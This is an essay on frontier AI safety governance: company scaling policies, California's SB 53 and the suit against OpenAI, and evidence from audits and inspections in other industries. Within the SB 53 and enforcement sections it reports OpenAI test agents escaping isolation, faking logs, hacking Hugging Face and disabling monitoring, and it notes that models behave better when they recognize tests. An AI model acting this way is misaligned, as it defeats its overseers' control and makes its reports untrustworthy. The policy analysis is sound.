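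In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop for years. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But when companies judge their own models, a promise to pause penalizes only the honest ones. A company that understates its model's abilities avoids the pause, and outsiders have little evidence to contradict it.

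Evidence about a model's risks is often unclear even to the company that built it. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky argues that if it had paused when the evidence was this ambiguous, people would have thought it was raising a false alarm.

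Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint. Karnofsky believes some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause as a chance to overtake them. If that is right, the repeated-game conditions in the previous section don't help much, because they assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to a race.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy did change behavior where its goals were achievable. Protecting models against people who try to trick them into giving weapons advice required work from teams across the company, and Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without a public target. The results for security were mixed, since the effort to protect weights may have drawn attention from more routine measures. By this account, the motivation came mainly from having a public goal that managers supported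 and would be embarrassed to miss, and this motivation can survive without a threat to stop training.

### What Anthropic gave up

Williams and Freund accept much of this defense but argue that the promise to pause was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. Releasing a model in open violation of the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. An actual pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but justifies the release anyway is unlikely to cause as much alarm.

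The change also damaged trust, because many people had understood the pause as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. People who relied on the old promise now have reason to discount the new ones. Other companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may use its example to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

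The new arrangements still depend heavily on Anthropic's own reporting. The company sets its own safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. A Risk Report automatically gets outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund suggest some promises that require few resources and that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

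On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That is persuasive if the pause was unlikely, as Williams and Freund thought even before the change. Version 3 makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also makes the admission matter less. The reports will be easier to trust once one of them contains a finding clearly bad for Anthropic's business.

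### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its framework's requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterward. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

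OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than any of Anthropic's, because a rival's release is public. Anthropic's old exception could apply when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, which outsiders would struggle to confirm. OpenAI also promises to announce publicly that it is using the exception.

The other conditions restrict companies less than they appear to. Once a dangerous system is on the market, almost any company can argue that releasing another adds little to the overall risk. If five companies make that argument in turn, the total increase may be large even though each was right about its own share. Staying more protective than the rival also requires little when the rival has almost no safeguards. A third company could then cite OpenAI's lower standard to justify lowering its own, and the least careful developer would end up setting the standard for the others.

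Google DeepMind makes the same argument about collective action but is less specific about what follows from it. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* states that certain safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. Google DeepMind (2025) had already argued that one company's security precautions are worth much less if others do not take them. Neither passage names an event that would allow the company to lower its standards, or commits the company to announcing it if it does. It is therefore unclear whether the passages create an exception or only call for others to join in.

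Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in April 2026 and was the first update without a press release, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The commentary calls the update an improvement overall but says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Turning separate promises into a mutual one

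All three companies have suggested that strong safeguards are worth more if their rivals adopt them too. Even so, a mutual promise to adopt them is difficult to start, as a simple example shows.

Suppose that a company values the outcome at 3 if it and all its rivals adopt costly safeguards, and at 0 if it adopts them while any rival does not. If it goes without, it gets 2 when all the others adopt them and 1 otherwise. If p is the chance that every rival adopts the safeguards, the company does better by joining them when

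3p > 2p + (1 − p)

A company benefits from adopting the safeguards only if the probability that all its rivals will adopt them is above 50 percent. With four rivals deciding independently, each would have to be more than 84 percent likely to adopt them. Everyone would be better off if all five companies adopted the safeguards, but a company will refuse if it moderately doubts that the others will adopt them.

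A conditional promise, such as Anthropic's second scenario, removes the danger of being the only careful company, because Anthropic has to match its competitors only after seeing strong evidence about them. But if all five companies make the same promise, each can wait indefinitely for the others' evidence unless one goes first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrations of safety that others can check, and its Risk Reports are a start. Outside reviewers would make the reports more convincing, although Anthropic notes that no well-established organizations do this work yet. Williams and Freund respond that a commitment to hire outside reviewers would encourage people to set up such organizations.

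Evidence and openness would not sway the kind of company that worries Karnofsky. If a company values being the only one without safeguards at 4 rather than 2, it does better without them whatever the others do. A mutual promise can include such a company only if someone can penalize it for defecting. Anthropic recommends that third parties, probably through national regulation, decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether the case is good enough. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should campaign harder for this, since its own reasoning implies that regulation is the solution.

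Voluntary promises may still affect what such regulation contains. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers are much more willing to require what AI companies already do than what none of them has tried. A modest promise that companies keep could therefore influence later laws more than an ambitious one they abandon, but it could also give legislators a lower standard to start from.

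## Disclosure laws that depend on companies' own reports

California was the first US state to turn promises like these into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The law doesn't require annual outside audits or a way to shut models down. A year before signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required both, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

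According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the thinking behind SB 53 is that companies hold most of the expertise, so they should design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law covers the disclosures in detail but gives much less detail on how anyone would verify them.

### Whom SB 53 covers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final text. They also removed the Attorney General's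 power to adjust who counts as a developer. Instead, the state's technology department sends the legislature recommended changes once a year.

Unlike EU law, SB 53 does not require developers to notify the regulator of a large training run. A developer that wrongly concludes its model is under the threshold will therefore tell the state nothing. This hardly matters for the best-known companies, which announce their models publicly, but it matters more for a company that trains a large model and uses it only internally.

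### The published framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework has to describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for how good the precautions must be, so a company can lawfully publish a weak framework if it is honest about the framework and follows it.

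The company must also publish a report with each new model, summarizing its risk assessments and their results. It can remove trade secrets and security details from these documents if it explains why and keeps the originals for five years. State officials read the same redacted version as everyone else. For models used internally, large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. The summary gives the office the company's conclusions but may omit the test results behind them.

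A dispute over an OpenAI coding model in February 2026 showed both the value and the limits of publication. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that rating the framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging OpenAI, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

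OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

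The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published its framework, its risk rating and its safety report. This is how disclosure is supposed to work. But whether the case was right depended partly on what the model could do, and OpenAI had run the tests of that itself. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

A court could hold OpenAI to an existing policy with loose wording. Anthropic reduced this risk for itself by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. The framework is thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company described as voluntary. Since SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework," Anthropic can argue that only the thinner document is binding. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause,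 which was in the voluntary policy.

Separating the two documents is defensible, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal would set easier goals. But it also lets the company choose which of its promises the state can enforce. SB 53 limits what Anthropic can say about either document, since it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

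### Which incidents the state hears about

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Both periods begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply without reporting much.

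The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A cyberattack that a model carries out on its own counts if it causes harm on the catastrophic scale described above. When California State Senator Scott Wiener promoted an earlier draft of the bill, his office listed "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. Legislators later restricted some categories to incidents that cause harm.

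In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, faked parts of their activity logs and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to announce it. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

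Snow's reading is not the only possible one. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. It excludes tests designed to bring out that behavior, but a hacking test is not obviously designed to make agents fake their logs. The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk," and the company that would have to report it is usually best able to judge whether it does.

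Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are not reporting incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized annual summaries by January 1, 2027, but these will cover only the incidents it has heard about.

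Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This is some evidence that the narrow definition had become hard to defend, even for a company that benefited from it.

### Penalties, and the rules in New York and Europe

Under SB 53, large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish a required document, mislead the public, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but that section of the code sets no penalty for them. An earlier draft of the bill set the cap at $10 million. If hiding something were worth €100 million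 to a company, as in the earlier example, California would have to prove about a hundred violations to cancel the gain.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had noted that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, could request amendments that might bring the state's RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on such changes. It sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's, imposes higher penalties for repeat violations, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

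| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as announced at signing | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
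| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

The EU's rules give the regulator more information than California's. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, agree to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on each new high-risk model by the time they release it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties but can propose its own way of doing so.

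The AI Office can also demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model, while SB 53 gives California no right to examine one. The difference may be smaller in practice, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that escapes during testing may never have reached the European market. Like California, the EU still depends on the company to recognize an incident and decide that it qualifies.

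### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July hack and similar incidents. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws instead of SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

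Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while removing safeguards during experiments and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI did not publicly disclose roughly two-thirds of the incidents. The figures don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. Some may have been brief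 escapes that harmed nobody, and SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behavior. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which OpenAI listed a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organizations and stronger safeguards. OpenAI also said that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. The statement did not address the gap between the two figures. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

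The closest thing to an official explanation for using older law is Snow's statement that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the same office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." Neither spoke for Bonta, and both discussed only the duty to report. SB 53 also bans misleading statements and penalizes a company that breaks its own framework, and Bonta alleges something close to both, so Snow's statement does not explain why the caption omits SB 53.

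The older laws do offer broader remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from those practices. The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

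### When a company does not volunteer the facts

Employees can tell the state about problems that a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger or a violation, and those who win a case can recover their lawyers' fees (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported the problem.

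The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the network and notices strange traffic from a test may therefore not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the committee's analysis shows that legislators removed contractors.

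SB 53's narrow definition of an incident limits what whistleblowers can safely report as well as what companies must report. To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Suppose that agents escape a test and damage another company's servers, but come nowhere near causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the state doesn't consider the escape reportable, the company breaks no reporting rule by keeping quiet about it, and an employee who discloses it may have no protection under SB 53.

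California's general labor law fills part of this gap. It protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. The network engineer could use it to report, for example, that the company was misleading its customers. But the engineer would have to connect the danger to an illegal act, which would be hard for someone who has seen only a few odd log entries.

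Investigators can use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testimony, without relying on an employee to risk coming forward. Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, and a coalition of state attorneys general had asked it for more transparency. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents.

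If Bonta describes it fairly, OpenAI's response was grudging, and even that came during an investigation. The state learned that there had been more than 80 incidents, but not much about each one. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to redact some details, such as protecting the organizations its agents hacked. Now that the state has sued, a judge can decide which redactions are justified and order OpenAI to produce the other details.

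Investigators also need to know that an incident happened before they can ask about it. In this case, the victim noticed the attack. Reuters later linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Victims and journalists can reveal an attack on someone else's computers, but they are unlikely to notice an agent that escapes its test and does nothing outside the company. A whistleblower is more useful for such incidents, because an insider can tell investigators which records to request.

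California's suit against OpenAI could make companies more or less willing to disclose. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Rivals will have a reason to publish less if the state wins mainly because of what OpenAI published, but more if it wins because OpenAI misled the public or withheld incidents. A law that required every large developer to report the same kinds of incidents would reduce the disadvantage of being more open than competitors.

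The October report also points to a problem that neither whistleblowers nor subpoenas can solve. If an agent disables monitoring, there may be no record of what it did afterward for the company to disclose or its employees to leak.

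## Audits, inspections and fines in regulated industries

A regulator that doubts a company's reports can have someone else check them. Environmental, aviation and workplace regulators have done this for decades, and researchers have measured how companies responded in several cases. These studies are a better guide than game theory to what outside checks could achieve for AI, although factory smoke is much easier to measure than an AI model's risks.

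### An experiment with auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to undergo an environmental audit every year. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times, measure pollutants and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports. People still didn't trust the audits. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than it usually cost to collect and analyze the samples, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

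Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
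- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per plant, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also rechecked a sample of plants that were still under the old system. About 56 percent of their readings met the legal standard, but the auditors had reported that 85 percent did. If auditors rarely reported compliant plants as violating the standard, they were falsely reporting about two-thirds of violations as compliant. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. In the terms of the inspection game, the chance that an audit detected a violation rose from about 35 percent to 86 percent.

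Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one. The old system's dishonesty therefore came more from its incentives than from the people it attracted. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure or disconnection from the power supply, for extreme violations.

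Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would help less if lenient auditors still won more business. The package made no clear difference to how many plants filed an audit, and between a quarter and a third filed none in a typical year. The money for audits also came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a permanent way to pay for honest audits.

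### Volkswagen and Boeing

Honest testers can still get a false result if the company controls how its product behaves during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments worked, but the test relied on Volkswagen to supply a car that would behave the same way on the road.

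Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. This worked because the software did not detect that the cars were being tested. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after US regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its new diesel models.

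AI evaluators face a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, reports that developers often decline to promise not to train their models on evaluators' test data. A model that has seen the questions may do well without being any safer. Some models also recognize tests, though no one designed them to, and may behave better as a result, so a developer can report a misleading result in good faith.

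The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some Boeing employees act as its representatives when approving aircraft, and according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing ended up certifying 96 percent of the parts for its 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these representatives perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software.

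The FAA had a practical reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and a government agency struggles to match their salaries. A 2020 law limited such delegation and strengthened protections for whistleblowers. An independent evaluator would avoid the conflict of interest that Boeing's representatives faced, but could still misjudge a product that behaves differently when tested.

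### What an inspection changes

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The study found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or companies' survival, although the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 percent.

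Levine described the study as a randomized trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but the US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate." The researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn its names from, so they picked the comparison companies themselves.

A later federal study used a proper lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years than the others. That result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). It probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others.

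The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each injury prevented. A typical inspection therefore has a modest effect but seems well worth the money. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would help most.

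The California researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because inspections also make companies keep better records. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal agency fined a few of them for poor recordkeeping. Similarly, if reports of AI safety incidents rise after a regulator starts asking about them, the reason may be that companies are reporting more honestly, rather than that they have become more dangerous.

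### How one company's penalty affects the others

Inspections in these studies changed the workplaces inspected. Fines can also change the behavior of companies that only hear about them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills violated their limits on two common water pollutants 423 times, but regulators issued only 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000 each, but their total came to less than $3,000 per violation.

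One additional fine against a mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the one that was. The effect on the other mills fell to about 27 percent in the second year. Shimshack and Ward argue that mills do not know how strict their regulator is and learn this when a neighbor is fined. The size of the fine mattered less, since making it 1 percent larger reduced the chance of a violation by only about 0.1 percent. Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

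The mills measured and reported their own pollution, so a mill trying to avoid a fine might have reported less pollution without reducing it. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this, because reported compliance was about the same whether or not an inspector was present. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers in advance. Regulators also did not issue fines at random, and a state that fines one mill may be tightening enforcement in other ways.

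Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009, the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about serious violators, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicize. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate that one press release improved other workplaces' compliance as much as 210 inspections. A summary by the American Economic Association says violations fell by 73 percent at workplaces within about three miles of a publicized violator, but only where employers faced a threat of union action. The press releases apparently worked because they informed workers who could act against their employers. AI companies have few unions, but they compete for a small number of skilled researchers, who might respond to bad publicity by leaving.

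These findings suggest that the EU AI Office's early decisions will influence other developers as well as the companies involved, because there are only a few leading developers and all of them can follow what happens to the others. They would also learn from a decision to ignore a clear violation. It is less certain that a small fine would be enough to deter them, because a paper mill probably gained much less from a month of excess pollution than an AI company could gain from releasing a model early.

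### Self-policing by chemical and nuclear companies

Chemical companies tried to regulate themselves after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Five years later, the main US trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

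King and Lenox's 2000 paper *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. It used data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the program's reputation. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly.

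Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member of Responsible Care could truthfully have advertised large reductions. But after 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members kept to about their earlier pace. Members may also have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not help its members reduce toxic emissions faster than non-members.

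The industry later replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, its representative said in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King's look back at the research, effective programs usually rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and many use third parties to check compliance.

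American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its teams inspect and rate every plant. King and Lenox note that INPO twice took its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can cost an operator money even if the government does nothing.

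The evidence for INPO's success comes mainly from a detailed history by the political scientist Joseph Rees, which has no comparison group like King and Lenox's. INPO also had an easier task because its industry had fewer companies and government regulation limited competition among them. The leading AI companies are few, but they compete fiercely, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI. An AI version of INPO would therefore start without one of the institute's main supports and, in many places, without a strong regulator.

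### The enforcement pyramid

Punishing every lapse wastes a regulator's effort on companies that would have fixed the problem if asked, but persuasion alone fails with companies that don't intend to comply. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid" to handle both. Persuasion is at its wide base because most cases should end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and finally license revocation. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

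The upper levels make the lower ones more effective, because a company takes advice more seriously if it knows what will happen if it ignores it. The levels in between matter because a regulator whose only serious sanction is to close a company down will rarely dare to use it, and companies will know this.

The evidence from the paper mills offers only partial support. Formal notices had no detectable effect, but regulators fined few violations, so a notice usually led to no further action. This suggests that companies ignore milder measures when they don't expect the regulator to escalate. The study does not show that notices would fail if fines reliably followed.

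The European Commission's preference for technical dialogue fits the base of the enforcement pyramid, and the Commission can escalate to fines and, at the top, an order to withdraw a model. That order may be hard to use against a product that millions of people and businesses rely on. California's SB 53 leaves less room to escalate because its penalties stop at $1 million per violation. A court order under the state's older laws, like the one California wants against OpenAI, could be a higher level.

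A regulator also needs time to escalate from mild to severe sanctions. It can start gently with a company that files late paperwork, because it will have another chance to act. If a first violation could cause irreversible harm, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, it makes more sense to start with severe sanctions or to require proof of safety beforehand.

### When penalties weaken goodwill

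Starting with persuasion has another advantage, because punishment can make people less willing to cooperate. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a test of this at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who picked up their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

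The economist Samuel Bowles has collected many similar findings. In one, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited sick leave in 2001 with a 15-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number of firefighters calling in sick over Christmas and New Year's Day rose about tenfold. Bowles argues that people can take an incentive as a sign that their employer distrusts them, or that a moral question has become a financial one.

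An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) fits the pyramid well. One player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. In some games, the first player could threaten a fine for returning too little. Second players returned the least when threatened with a fine and the most when the first player could have threatened one but chose not to. Holding a sanction in reserve may therefore produce more goodwill than threatening it or not having one.

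Penalties do not always crowd out goodwill. When Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, their use fell by more than 90 percent within weeks. Bowles suggests that a publicity campaign had already persuaded shoppers that the bags were a public nuisance, so the tax reinforced the moral message. The paper mills reacted to fines very differently from the parents in Haifa. Parents learned from the 10-shekel fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late, while managers who saw a neighboring mill fined learned that the regulator was willing to act.

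Companies may also be less sensitive than individuals to signs of distrust, particularly if shareholders expect them to cut any cost the law allows. But regulators still depend on the goodwill of people inside companies, such as an engineer deciding whether to mention a strange log entry. If a company suffers as much for reporting an incident as for hiding it, the engineer's managers will prefer not to report it. The paper mills' regulators avoided this problem because a mill that reported a violation usually paid nothing, while an employee who falsified a report could go to prison.

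### Who evaluates AI companies

AI companies already invite outsiders to test some of their models. The arrangements Brundage and colleagues describe, as of January 2026, resemble Gujarat's old system in several ways.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Leading AI companies, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
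| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Philanthropists and AI companies |
| What the auditor can examine | The plant's production process, pollution controls and emissions | The same | Usually only the model's answers |
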